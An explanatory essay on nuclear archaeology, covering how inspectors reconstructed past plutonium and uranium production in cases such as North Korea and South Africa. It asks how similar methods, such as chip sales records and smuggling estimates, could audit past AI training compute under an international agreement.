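# Nuclear archaeology as a model for auditing past AI compute use

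## Why declarations about past production need checking

Nuclear archaeology uses physical traces and records to reconstruct past production of fissile material and test a declaration about it. Fissile material means plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which can sustain the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. Researchers have developed the field since about 1990 for cases where states give up a weapons programme or cut their arsenals and have to account for what they made. Governments that agreed to limit artificial intelligence (AI) would similarly need to establish what AI training had taken place before inspections began, and on which chips.

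Natural uranium contains only 0.711% uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. An enrichment plant raises that share to about 93% for typical weapons use and leaves behind a far larger mass of depleted uranium, called tails. Plutonium comes from reactors, where uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239 at about one gram per megawatt-day. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, judged fissile material to be by far the most difficult and expensive part of a weapon to produce. A state that has kept some can therefore return to weapons quickly, even if it has dismantled everything else.

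A state that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 without nuclear weapons must declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. This baseline declaration sets out what the state holds and has produced, and inspectors measure later changes against it. It is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the declared store and measuring the contents. Completeness concerns material that nobody has shown them, so they have to test it indirectly, by working out from the programme's history how much material there should be and comparing that with the amount in the store.

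Honest governments also make mistakes in accounting for the plutonium they have produced. According to the review article *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* (2024), the United States in 2009 held 2.4 tons less plutonium than its records indicated, a difference in theory large enough for hundreds of weapons. Nobody knows whether the missing material ever existed. In 1996 American officials thought that 3.4 tons of plutonium had gone into waste; later assessments put the figure at 12.7 tons, more than a tenth of everything the country had produced. Britain destroyed many of its early records, and some of the surviving figures lack units of mass. A large, old programme will show a gap between its records and its stock even if everyone involved was honest, so a gap is poor evidence of cheating but can easily hide it.

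Monitoring current activity does not reveal past production. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, as AMC Insights (2026) recounts, Soviet inspectors watched the trucks leaving a Hercules plant in Utah, and American inspectors did the same at a Soviet plant. Neither team could learn anything that way about trucks that had left before it arrived. Nuclear archaeology also differs from tracing seized material, where investigators have a sample and want to know where it came from. In nuclear archaeology, they know the facility but doubt its stated output. The laboratory methods overlap, and *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024) treats the history of irradiated material as a matter for nuclear forensics as well.

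### Fetter's argument about records

Fetter wrote at an optimistic time, when the United States and Russia had agreed to cut their arsenals from some 50,000 warheads to fewer than 10,000 and several smaller states had backed away from acquiring nuclear weapons. He worried that a government might keep enough material for a dozen bombs "just in case", and that other governments' fear of such a reserve might stall disarmament even if no reserve existed.

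His procedure begins with inspectors asking for a detailed production history and the original operating records behind it. For a reactor, these cover the fuel loaded, its burnup (the energy drawn from each kilogram), the reactor's power, and the flow and temperature of the coolant. Inspectors check that the records agree with the declaration and with one another. They then check records of mining, uranium purchases, fuel fabrication, electricity use and reprocessing (the chemical separation of plutonium from spent fuel), because a false declaration would have to be consistent with those too.

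People who know a plant well can still write a false declaration that fits the physical evidence. Fetter gives two examples. A state that had secretly separated plutonium could hide the spent fuel and invent a reactor history with no refuelling that would leave the reactor in exactly its present condition. A state that had made highly enriched uranium could claim to have made low-enriched uranium for power stations instead, choosing an amount that would have used the same raw uranium and enrichment effort. The amount of depleted uranium left over, known as tails, would not expose the lie, because by Fetter's figures 1,000 kg of tails could be left over from making either 5.5 kg of weapons-grade uranium or 220 kg of reactor fuel.

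Anyone who forges old paper records runs some risk of being caught, because paper fibres and inks change over the years, a country has only so many paper mills, and an examiner can compare signatures. But a genuine old record may still be inaccurate, by accident or on purpose. Recent records are probably computer files, which, Fetter observed, somebody could alter easily and without detection. The records of an AI training run are computer files from the start, so they have the same weakness unless the developer did something in advance to lock their contents.

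When records leave doubts, inspectors need physical evidence. A plant's design is not enough, because the same plant could have been operated in many different ways. Fetter proposed looking for traces of past operation in the permanent parts of reactor cores and in the isotopes of enrichment tails. He expected inspectors to need this evidence in a minority of cases, because he thought most states would declare in good faith and have consistent records to support their declarations. *Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology* (Reistad, Glaser and colleagues, 2022) later proposed a framework for using operating records alongside the forensic techniques, with a small Norwegian research reactor, JEEP II, as its test case.

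### North Korea, 1992

North Korea's initial declaration to the IAEA described a single reprocessing campaign. In 1990, it said, technicians had processed some damaged fuel rods from the gas-graphite reactor at Yongbyon and obtained 84 grams of plutonium, while the rest of the first fuel load stayed in the reactor. (Fetter's 1993 paper has North Korea claiming to have separated none at all. The later account is the more specific, with a date, a quantity and a source.)

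The inspectors measured the plutonium they received and found that 2.4% of it was plutonium-240. They also sampled the liquid waste from reprocessing, where plutonium-240 made up about 2.25% of the plutonium traces. The plutonium-240 fraction rises the longer fuel stays in a reactor, because some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron, so the fraction can roughly identify a batch. If all the waste had come from the one declared campaign, the two fractions should have matched.

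*Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* reports that the IAEA concluded North Korea had separated kilograms more plutonium than it declared. The agency could not establish where the extra plutonium came from. North Korea might have unloaded more fuel from the Yongbyon reactor than it admitted, processed fuel from a nearby Soviet-supplied research reactor, or both, and inspectors never fully reconstructed the production history. The 84 grams may have been an accurate figure for the declared batch, but the declaration was incomplete, and a difference of 0.15 percentage points was enough to reveal this.

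The inspectors might have learned more by measuring more isotopes. The same article models an imaginary programme that declares one campaign, run 30 years ago at a burnup of 0.8 megawatt-days per kilogram, and conceals another, run 10 years ago at 1.8. The analysis recovers both dates and both burnups from the calculated composition of the mixed waste. The exercise is deliberately simplified, but it suggests that inspectors could test a new North Korean declaration more rigorously than they tested the old one.

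### South Africa, 1992–93

After giving up the nuclear weapons it had built, South Africa gave the IAEA thousands of pages of documents, although no rule requires a state to supply details of its nuclear past. Inspectors used the documents to calculate how much highly enriched uranium the country should have. If South Africa had declared much less, that would have suggested it was hiding the rest.

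The weak point was the tails. Uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant leaves it either in the product or in the waste, so inspectors can find the amount in the product by subtraction:

uranium-235 in product = uranium-235 in feed − uranium-235 in waste

The tails outweigh the product so heavily that a tiny error in their uranium-235 concentration causes a large error in the estimate of the product. Fetter's 1,000 kg of tails correspond to 5.5 kg of weapons-grade product. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the tails concentration changes the estimate of uranium-235 in that product by 0.1 kg, or about 2%. South Africa had only limited knowledge of what its various wastes contained. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* reports that, by South Africa's own calculations, uncertainty about the tails led to an uncertainty of 526 kg in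 the uranium-235 in its highly enriched product.

South Africa put the actual discrepancy between expected and measured stock at less than a fifth of the 526 kg margin of error. In 1993 the IAEA accordingly found the declaration consistent with the plant's operating history, but with so large a margin it could not strictly rule out that South Africa had made more than it declared. The analyst Thomas Cochran proposed remeasuring the tails more accurately to shrink the margin. Inspectors stated that the highly enriched uranium was fully accounted for only after all the wastes had been fully measured, which took several years.

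One contradictory sample was enough to show that North Korea's account of its past production was incomplete. Resolving the questions about South Africa's account took years of measurement, and it also required a willing government, a small programme and surviving records.

### What an AI agreement would have to establish at the start

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is the closest equivalent in AI to kilograms of plutonium. It is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the peak rate of each chip, the share of that peak actually used (the utilisation), and the running time. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform 990 trillion operations a second. A thousand of them at 40% utilisation perform about 10^24 operations in thirty days.

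That is also the ceiling in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Its drafters concede that the political will for it does not exist, but it shows in detail where a treaty would depend on information about the past.

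The draft covers existing chips from the start. It forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (chips with the combined computing power of 16 H100s) together outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues argue that tracking only new chips would not be enough, even though these will soon outnumber the old, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's stock. They also think voluntary registration would not help much, because China and the United States will each assume the other is hiding chips. Fetter had the same suspicion about plutonium reserves.

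Under the draft, further training of any model that predates the agreement counts as post-training and has a lower limit, 10^23 FLOP. The existing models themselves may exceed the limit for new ones. The drafters estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B roughly 5 × 10^24. A government that trained a forbidden model after signing would therefore gain by claiming it was trained before. To prevent that, the baseline would have to list existing models, the compute used to train each, and some evidence of when the training took place.

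Auditors also need to look for earlier training runs that nobody has declared. Scher and colleagues argue that if a model exists whose mere use could do catastrophic harm, limits on training are no longer enough and governments must also control inference, the running of finished models. At the start of an agreement, governments don't know what their rivals have already trained, and without that information they could hardly choose between limiting training alone and controlling inference as well. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements, complains that a regime which detects a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". This is a fair criticism of slow monitoring, but even late information would help governments make that initial choice.

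The most developed scheme for checking AI compute, set out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), adapts an IAEA framework. It splits the task in a way that resembles correctness and completeness. Inspectors would verify that declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules and that no undeclared uses exist, in either known or hidden data centres. For known data centres, they would use compute accounting, which compares the declared uses of a set of chips with what those chips could have computed in the same period. The scheme involves regular checks with measuring equipment or chip features in place. For the years before these were in place, inspectors would have to work out the number of chips, the running time and the utilisation from whatever evidence remained.

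Inspectors would need the cooperation of the state they are inspecting. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) finds that states cannot reliably see the details of each other's computing. Satellites and intelligence work can give a rough picture of a rival's investment in chips and power supply, but they reveal little about how the chips have been used.

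### What AI researchers have taken from nuclear verification

Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed non-proliferation treaties, American–Soviet arms limits and test bans, and found no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each type. Weaker earlier systems did fail, above all an IAEA system that focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while under inspection, and governments greatly strengthened the rules as a result.

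Baker reaches the fairly hopeful conclusion that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties for AI would be no greater than those nuclear inspectors have managed before. This preparation includes developing affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and setting up a limited verification system early so that governments can extend it quickly once they want to. Baker has in mind large training runs on chips with built-in verification mechanisms. These mechanisms can report on what a chip does only once they are working, so the conclusion does not apply to earlier training.

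*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history in four areas, which are the early governance of a new technology, security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Critics often dismiss the analogy because AI is software, moves fast and belongs largely to private companies. Hatz replies that much of the analogy's use does not depend on close resemblance. Nuclear history supplies concepts for describing strategic rivalry and makes it possible to discuss radical proposals, and learning that a nuclear method would fail for AI is also a finding. The reply is persuasive for concepts and warnings, but a measurement works only if the physical or digital trace exists, so the differences between a reactor and a data centre matter much more there.

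*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) borrows most concretely from nuclear safeguards. It goes through 24 tools of the IAEA's safeguards department, looks for an AI counterpart to each, and discusses three at length. Krawec rates a public database of open-source information, modelled on one that the IAEA refreshes twice a day, as highly feasible because researchers could build it without anyone's consent. Voluntary reporting by AI developers is rated medium. An itemised inventory of the hardware in each data centre is the closest of the three to a baseline declaration, but it is rated low because it would require a central body with the power to demand it. The database may be more useful for a baseline than its limited purpose suggests. If it holds shipping information and model announcements saved at the time, inspectors could later check a government's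 own account of those years against them.

Krawec attributes the IAEA's effectiveness to cross-checking what states report, what inspectors collect and what others publish. The inspectors Fetter describes do the same when they compare reactor logs with electricity bills. Nuclear archaeology's methods for reconstructing past production can be compared with proposals for accounting for the compute used in past AI training. Daley comes close to this comparison in suggesting that an agreement could compel data centres to produce logs of how their operators have used them. Fetter's inspectors also start with logs, and his objection to computer files would apply to an audit that relied only on data centre logs.

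## How reactor parts and uranium waste record past production

The physical evidence of plutonium production comes from neutrons. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays within minutes into neptunium-239 and then, over several days, into plutonium-239. Each fission releases about 2.4 neutrons. In steady operation, one of them causes the next fission, 0.4 are lost, and about one turns an atom of uranium-238 into plutonium.

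Some neutrons also strike the permanent parts of the core, such as its metal structure and the graphite blocks that slow neutrons down (the moderator), and turn atoms there into heavier isotopes of the same element or into other elements. Operators replace the fuel regularly, but the graphite usually stays for the life of the reactor. The number of altered atoms in it depends on the neutron fluence, which is the total number of neutrons that have passed through a unit area of the material over its lifetime. Inspectors can therefore use the altered atoms to estimate the fluence, and the fluence to estimate how much plutonium the reactor produced.

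### Fetter's proposal for reactors

Fetter proposed measuring radioactive isotopes that neutrons create in a reactor's permanent parts. A useful isotope must be almost absent from nature and have a half-life of at least 100 years, so that little of it decays before inspectors arrive. Noble gases are unsuitable because they leak out. Fission products, uranium, plutonium, similar heavy elements, and the decay products of all these are also unsuitable, because a burst fuel rod could have contaminated the sample with them. Slow neutrons must also produce the isotope from a naturally occurring one. Of 67 long-lived radionuclides that do not exist in nature, only ten meet these criteria.

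The reactor part must also contain a reasonable quantity of the parent element, which should be the only important source of the isotope being measured. Carbon-14 doesn't meet the second condition, even though graphite is almost pure carbon, because nitrogen also turns into carbon-14. Eight parts per million of nitrogen produce as much of it as all the carbon-13 in the graphite. Fetter chose calcium-41 and nickel-59 for graphite, and nickel-59 and nickel-63 for steel.

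For small fluences the arithmetic is simple:

N_y ≈ N_x⁰σΦ

N_y is the concentration of the radionuclide now, and N_x⁰ is the concentration of its parent isotope when the reactor started. Φ is the fluence, and σ is the cross-section, the effective target area one parent nucleus presents to a neutron, measured in barns (1 barn = 10⁻²⁴ cm²). The approximation holds as long as neutrons have transformed only a small fraction of either isotope and hardly any of the radionuclide has decayed.

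Calcium-40 makes up 97% of natural calcium and becomes calcium-41 with a cross-section of 0.41 barn. Fetter's figures imply that a reactor run for a single production cycle might reach a fluence of 10²⁰ neutrons per cm². At that fluence,

σΦ = 0.41 × 10⁻²⁴ × 10²⁰ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁵

so 41 of every million calcium-40 atoms have become calcium-41. The purest samples of graphite from the American production reactors at Hanford contained 0.13 parts per million of calcium. In such graphite the calcium-41 would amount to about 5 parts per trillion. That is measurable, since laboratories were already detecting carbon-14 at concentrations thousands of times lower.

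The same formula gives a first guess at the plutonium. Standard nuclear data tables put the capture cross-section of uranium-238 at about 2.7 barns for slow neutrons. A core of 50 tons of natural uranium contains about 49,600 kg of uranium-238, so at the same fluence

plutonium ≈ 49,600 kg × 2.7 × 10⁻²⁴ × 10²⁰ ≈ 13 kg

This figure is too high. *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology* (de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, 2021) simulates the whole history of North Korea's Yongbyon reactor, which has a 50-ton core, and arrives at 77 kg of plutonium for a fluence of 1.95 × 10²¹, or about 4 kg for every 10²⁰. *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer* (Gesh, 2004) pairs a fluence of about 10²¹ in BEPO, an older British reactor, with a burnup of 1,700 megawatt-days per ton. At one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, that is 8.5 kg for a 50-ton core at 10²⁰, which is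 between the other two figures.

The hand calculation overestimates plutonium for three reasons. It assumes that the fuel receives the same fluence as the graphite, but the outer layer of a fuel rod absorbs many slow neutrons before they reach the middle. It treats every neutron as slow, but the simulated fluence includes neutrons of every speed, and uranium-238 captures most fast ones much less readily. It also assumes that all the plutonium survives, but some undergoes fission. The calculation also misses some plutonium, because uranium-238 is very good at capturing neutrons at certain intermediate speeds. The formula works well for a trace of calcium in graphite, but a usable plutonium figure requires a computer model of the particular reactor. Fetter expected a final accuracy of about 10%, limited mainly by the model and the operating records, since laboratories could measure the isotopes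 to within a few percent.

### The graphite isotope ratio method

To use Fetter's formula, inspectors have to know how much of the parent element the graphite originally contained. Calcium in the Hanford samples ranged from 0.13 to 210 parts per million, so without knowing the initial amount, a given concentration of calcium-41 could correspond to fluences more than a thousandfold apart. In the 1990s Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed the graphite isotope ratio method, which avoids this problem by measuring the ratio of two isotopes of the same impurity. The natural ratio is known, so inspectors don't need to know how much of the impurity the graphite contained.

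Kang (2011), in *Using the Graphite Isotope Ratio Method to Verify the DPRK’s Plutonium-Production Declaration*, credits the method to Fetter. The principle is the same, but Fetter proposed measuring concentrations of newly formed radionuclides, whereas the laboratory relies largely on ratios of stable isotopes. For example, neutrons destroy boron-10 much faster than boron-11, so the ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 falls from its natural value of about 0.25. In Kang's simulation of the Yongbyon reactor, the ratio along one fuel channel falls to about 0.05 at the ends and 0.003 in the middle, where the most neutrons pass. In heavily used reactors, so little boron-10 remains that titanium, whose isotopes change more slowly, is a better choice.

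In the procedure Gesh describes, a machine inserted into a fuel channel cuts out a plug of graphite about 1 cm across and 2 cm long. Technicians clean the plug to remove stray boron and any leaked fuel, then measure its isotope ratios in a mass spectrometer. A computer model of one channel converts the ratios into grams of plutonium per centimetre of the adjacent fuel. At one point in the BEPO reactor, the result was 0.16 grams per centimetre. A core can have 2,000 channels, each some six metres long, so analysts sample a small number of points and fit a smooth three-dimensional map to the results to estimate total plutonium production.

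The main test took place from 1995 to 1997 at Trawsfynydd, a nuclear power station in Wales. The laboratory took 90 samples from one reactor and estimated its lifetime production at 3.63 tons without seeing the operator's plutonium figures. Wood, Reid and colleagues (2002), in *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium*, report that this was within 0.3% of the operator's records. The calculated standard error of 5.2% is a better guide to the method's accuracy, since a single close match could be partly luck. The analysts also had to correct for a bias caused by the scarcity of titanium in the graphite. The operator had supplied the reactor's design, operating conditions and fuel history, which a hostile state might withhold or falsify.

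Estimates of plutonium production are only moderately less accurate when analysts know less about how the reactor ran. Wood and colleagues cite a calculation in which about 30 well-placed samples gave a standard error of 7%, even though the graphite temperature was known only to within 400 °C. With realistic knowledge of the operating conditions, the error fell to about 2.6%. Reducing it much further would be of little use, because 1 to 5% of the plutonium is lost in reprocessing, and that loss is uncertain by 1 to 2% of production.

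Wood and colleagues wanted to use the method in Russia, where published estimates of weapons plutonium ranged from 125 to 150 tons. All 13 Russian production reactors used graphite. If the estimate for each reactor had an independent error of 5%, the error in the total would be only about 1.4%, but the reactors have similar designs, so their errors would partly coincide. The Russian cores were disturbed more during operation than the one in Wales. Operators replaced the graphite sleeves that line the fuel channels, so a sample from a sleeve would show only part of the fluence. Cooling water leaked into some cores and may have brought in fresh impurities with natural isotope ratios, which would make the fluence look too low. Inspectors can sample around such places while the core is intact. After a core is dismantled, the isotopes remain in the graphite, but nobody knows where in the core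 each block belonged.

### Yongbyon and other types of reactor

No inspector has yet tested the method at Yongbyon. Kang took isotope ratios from a detailed simulation, as if from samples at 200 locations in a quarter of the core, and used them to estimate 42.84 kg of plutonium. The simulation's own total was 42.39 kg. This close agreement shows that the step from local values to a total works, but the comparison does not test the effect of contaminated samples or a wrong model.

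De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt put production up to 2020 at 77 kg, give or take 9.9 kg. The margin reflects outsiders' ignorance of how hard and how steadily the reactor ran, and graphite samples could reduce it. How much they would help depends on the choice of isotopes, which de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt compare by means of a sensitivity factor S:

relative error in fluence = relative error in ratio ÷ S

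S is the percentage change in the isotope ratio for a 1% change in fluence. A 1% measurement error would cause an error in the plutonium total of 0.6 kg using boron and 5.6 kg using one pair of samarium isotopes. The samarium error is larger than the amount North Korea is assumed to need for a weapon, which is 5 kg or less. The ratio of another samarium pair stops changing at about a fifth of the reactor's present fluence, so it would be useful only if North Korea had replaced the graphite before one of its last production runs.

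Another proposal is for inspectors to place "monitor tags", small pieces of metal containing well-chosen isotopes, in a working reactor and collect them later. In simulations, a tag left in for a year lets inspectors estimate plutonium production to within 0.7%, even with a 2% measurement error. Nobody has designed an actual tag, and inspectors couldn't use one to estimate production before it was installed.

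Israel, India and Pakistan have relied more on reactors moderated by heavy water, which have no graphite to sample. Gasner and Glaser (2011), in *Nuclear Archaeology for Heavy-Water-Moderated Plutonium Production Reactors*, suggest sampling the calandria, the aluminium vessel that holds the heavy water and surrounds the fuel channels. Boron-10 disappears too quickly at the higher neutron fluences there, so they recommend isotopes of chlorine, calcium, titanium and nickel. Their results are calculations for a Canadian reactor design, and they call for a full-scale trial. Gerlach, Gesh and colleagues (2009), in *Final Report on Isotope Ratio Techniques for Light Water Reactors*, apply the same principle to light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor.

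A correct fluence can still leave the plutonium total uncertain. If operators put lithium-6 in the core as well as uranium-238, some neutrons make tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons, instead of plutonium, with almost the same effect on the reactor's structure. Fetter concluded that inspectors could check only whether the declared plutonium and tritium together matched the fluence. This matters most for heavy-water reactors, which the United States used to make both materials. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt point to later research on distinguishing plutonium production from tritium production.

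### Uranium-234 in the tails

Enrichment leaves no neutron damage, so Fetter looked for evidence in the uranium waste, known as tails. Natural uranium contains about 54 parts per million of a third isotope, uranium-234, which is lighter than uranium-235 and moves towards the enriched product even faster. Making weapons-grade uranium takes a longer chain of separation stages than making reactor fuel, and the longer chain draws off more of the uranium-234. Tails from weapons production should therefore contain less uranium-234 than tails from reactor fuel production.

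Fetter calculated the uranium-234 content of tails with 0.2% uranium-235. They contain 7.19 parts per million after the production of 3% enriched fuel and 6.405 after the production of weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 90%. A mass spectrometer can easily detect this 11% drop. But most of the change happens at low enrichment. Tails from 20% enriched uranium contain 6.52 parts per million, less than 2% above the weapons-grade figure. The test can therefore separate ordinary fuel from highly enriched uranium, but it is much weaker at showing how highly enriched the product was.

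The uranium-234 content of natural ore also varies by more than 10%, as much as the difference the test relies on. Inspectors would need to know that all the uranium came from the same source, or measure samples of the ore or the product. If a plant produced fuel and weapons-grade uranium at the same time, the tails would have an intermediate value that fits many production histories.

A state could also hide the incriminating tails. Fetter thought this would be hard on a large scale, since concealing a tenth of American highly enriched uranium production would mean hiding 100,000 tons of depleted uranium. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (Connick, Hirst and colleagues, 2021) calls hiding waste containers "trivially easy". That is probably true for a small programme. By Fetter's figures, producing 50 kg of weapons-grade uranium, enough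 for three or four weapons, leaves about 9 tons of tails, which would fit into a single large American storage tank. Dating the tails would make deception harder. Uranium-235 slowly decays into protactinium-231, whose build-up shows when the uranium left the plant, so a cheat would have to remove all the tails from a certain period and account for the gap.

### Gaskets and reprocessing waste

Connick and colleagues looked for evidence in the plant's equipment instead. Enrichment plants process uranium as a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and may seal their pipes with gaskets made of PTFE (Teflon). Uranium gives off alpha particles, which penetrate about 20 micrometres into the plastic and permanently break its long molecules. The shorter fragments crystallise more readily, so a damaged sample releases more heat when it solidifies after melting. Most of the alpha particles come from uranium-234,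 which becomes more abundant as enrichment rises, so a year of producing highly enriched uranium damages the gaskets more than a year of producing reactor fuel.

The team fired helium ions, which are the same as alpha particles, into PTFE film. Undamaged film released 18.9 joules per gram. From their measurements they estimated 20.5 joules per gram after a year's exposure to 5% enriched uranium, 22.9 at 20% enrichment, and 27.3 at 90%, and these differences were statistically clear. Distinguishing a little weapons-grade uranium from some 280 times as much reactor fuel takes two samples from different parts of the plant. The method looks promising, but all the damage in the experiment came from an accelerator. Gaskets from a real plant would have an unknown manufacturing history, and an operator who replaced them would remove the evidence.

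Reprocessing waste can outlast the reactor. In 1992, North Korea's waste showed that the country's declaration was incomplete, and researchers have since tried to learn more about a reactor's history from such waste. *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* describes a statistical method that starts with a range of possible histories and uses measured isotope ratios to narrow it. On 600 simulated samples, each from a single batch of fuel, the method identified the reactor type almost without error, and in 573 cases it also recovered the burnup, age, initial enrichment and power density.

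The results were worse for waste from two batches mixed together. When both batches had low burnup, the method mostly failed to recover their histories. This case matters most to inspectors because weapons-grade plutonium comes from low-burnup fuel. The earlier calculation did separate two imaginary North Korean-style campaigns, but it covered only one chosen example. The mixture test used a model of a power reactor and assumed 10% uncertainty in every ratio. Better measurements and a model of the right reactor might improve the results.

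### Small errors and large numbers of weapons

An error of a few percent would satisfy most engineers, but 5.2% of the plutonium from Trawsfynydd is about 190 kg, and *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* notes that a moderately sophisticated weapon may need only 3 to 4 kg. (The Trawsfynydd plutonium came from a power station, but the arithmetic is the same for a military reactor.)

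The article's rough estimate for North Korea assumes stocks of 35 kg of plutonium and 750 kg of highly enriched uranium. If the plutonium figure is uncertain by 10% and the uranium figure by 20%, the combined uncertainty is 3.5 kg of plutonium and 150 kg of uranium, or around seven warheads. That may be too low, because the article also says a moderately sophisticated weapon needs 12 to 15 kg of highly enriched uranium, and at that rate the same errors would amount to eleven or more warheads. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from uranium, for which the physical methods are weakest.

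Nuclear archaeology can put a limit on how much a state might be hiding, but it cannot rule out a few hidden bombs, and in a country with a large programme it might miss hundreds even with excellent accuracy. The 2.4 tons of plutonium missing from the American stock in 2009 could make at least 600 weapons at 4 kg each, but are only about 2% of the 111 tons the United States had produced or acquired. A measurement with a 2% error could not show whether that plutonium ever existed.

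### Four conditions for good physical evidence

These traces differ in quality, and four conditions explain most of the differences. First, the best traces form unavoidably. Running a graphite reactor always sends neutrons through the graphite, so inspectors can use the trace even if nobody planned for an inspection decades earlier. Monitor tags, by contrast, exist only if somebody installs them.

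Both the trace and the object that contains it must also last. Stable isotopes do not decay, and calcium-41 has a half-life of 103,000 years. Graphite in a sealed core is less likely to be lost than a gasket, which a mechanic can replace, or a tank of tails, which a truck can haul away.

To estimate how much material was produced, inspectors need a trace that scales with production. Boron isotope ratios in reactor parts are useful because they keep changing as plutonium accumulates, until the boron-10 is nearly gone. Damage to a pipe gasket is less useful because it scales with radiation dose, which is only indirectly related to how much uranium passed through the pipe.

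Finally, good evidence is hard to forge. Gesh considers the graphite method resistant to tampering because only neutrons can change the isotope ratios in the required way. Connick and colleagues found that the depth of the damage to PTFE also helps expose forgery, because a simple ion beam would leave a different profile from uranium gas. Fetter acknowledged that a state might disguise the composition of its tails, but thought the work would be burdensome and might attract attention. Combining several kinds of evidence makes forgery harder still, because a state understating its plutonium would have to alter the graphite, the reprocessing waste and the operating records so that they all agreed.

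## What chips, sales and electricity reveal about past AI computing

An auditor can use chip makers' revenue reports, customs records of imports, electricity bills and satellite photographs of building sites to estimate how much computing a country could have done. These records exist whether or not anyone is planning a treaty. Auditors have to rely on them because training an AI model does not leave behind a new material that inspectors could weigh or sample. Estimating how much computing the country actually did, and for what purpose, is harder.

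### Counting the chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a dataset from a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates how many AI chips the main designers have sold. Because the designers do not consistently disclose exact figures, Epoch AI starts from reported revenue for Nvidia and AMD and divides it among chip models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026.

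Finding out who owns the chips is harder. Epoch AI estimates this partly from Nvidia's remarks to investors about how much of its revenue comes from "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies. These estimates may be good enough for studying the industry, but an auditor would need the seller's customer list.

Good physical evidence in nuclear archaeology forms unavoidably, lasts, scales with production and is hard to forge. Sales records do fairly well by these standards. Companies need them for their own accounts, and the seller still has a copy if the buyer destroys its own. But sales records do not scale with the amount of training, because the invoice is the same whether a chip ran constantly or was never used. The date of first use is also uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that chips enter service one quarter after their sale. If the delay were two quarters, chips sold a year before an inspection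 could have run for at most six months, not nine.

Sales records are also less trustworthy if a government controls the chip maker. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists making chips domestically and using older ones as ways to evade checks based on customs data.

### Undeclared chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have supplied some anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate is based on indictments and journalists' investigations, so it is a fair test of what outsiders can learn about a country's undeclared chips.

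A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, and Epoch AI estimated each stage separately. The diversion estimate begins with alleged cases totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly nine-tenths of which come from two cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, although Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Like a gap in plutonium accounts, the difference of about 50,000 does not prove where the missing processors went, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

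Epoch AI then reduces the total to allow for false or overstated allegations and increases it to allow for undetected smuggling. The detection rate is the largest source of uncertainty. Epoch AI's median for this rate is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The main text gives a 90% range of 10 to 80%, while a footnote gives 10 to 60%. Before any reduction for doubtful allegations, 282,000 detected chips would imply a total of about 350,000 at a detection rate of 80%, and 2.8 million at 10%. The final diversion estimate has a median of 530,000.

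The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells in a year. In 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops. Annual sales per seller are much less certain, ranging from about 200 to 12,000 chips. The median estimate, which allows for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, is 700,000 chips.

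The two medians are close, but the estimates are not fully independent because some of the same chips probably appear in both. Epoch AI combines the estimates by averaging random draws from each, and acknowledges that this narrows the interval. If both estimates contain the same errors, the published interval is too narrow. Earlier estimates are not independent checks either. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, developed much of the resale method for its own 2024 estimate, and the newsletter ChinaTalk started from that estimate to reach a cumulative figure of 452,000.

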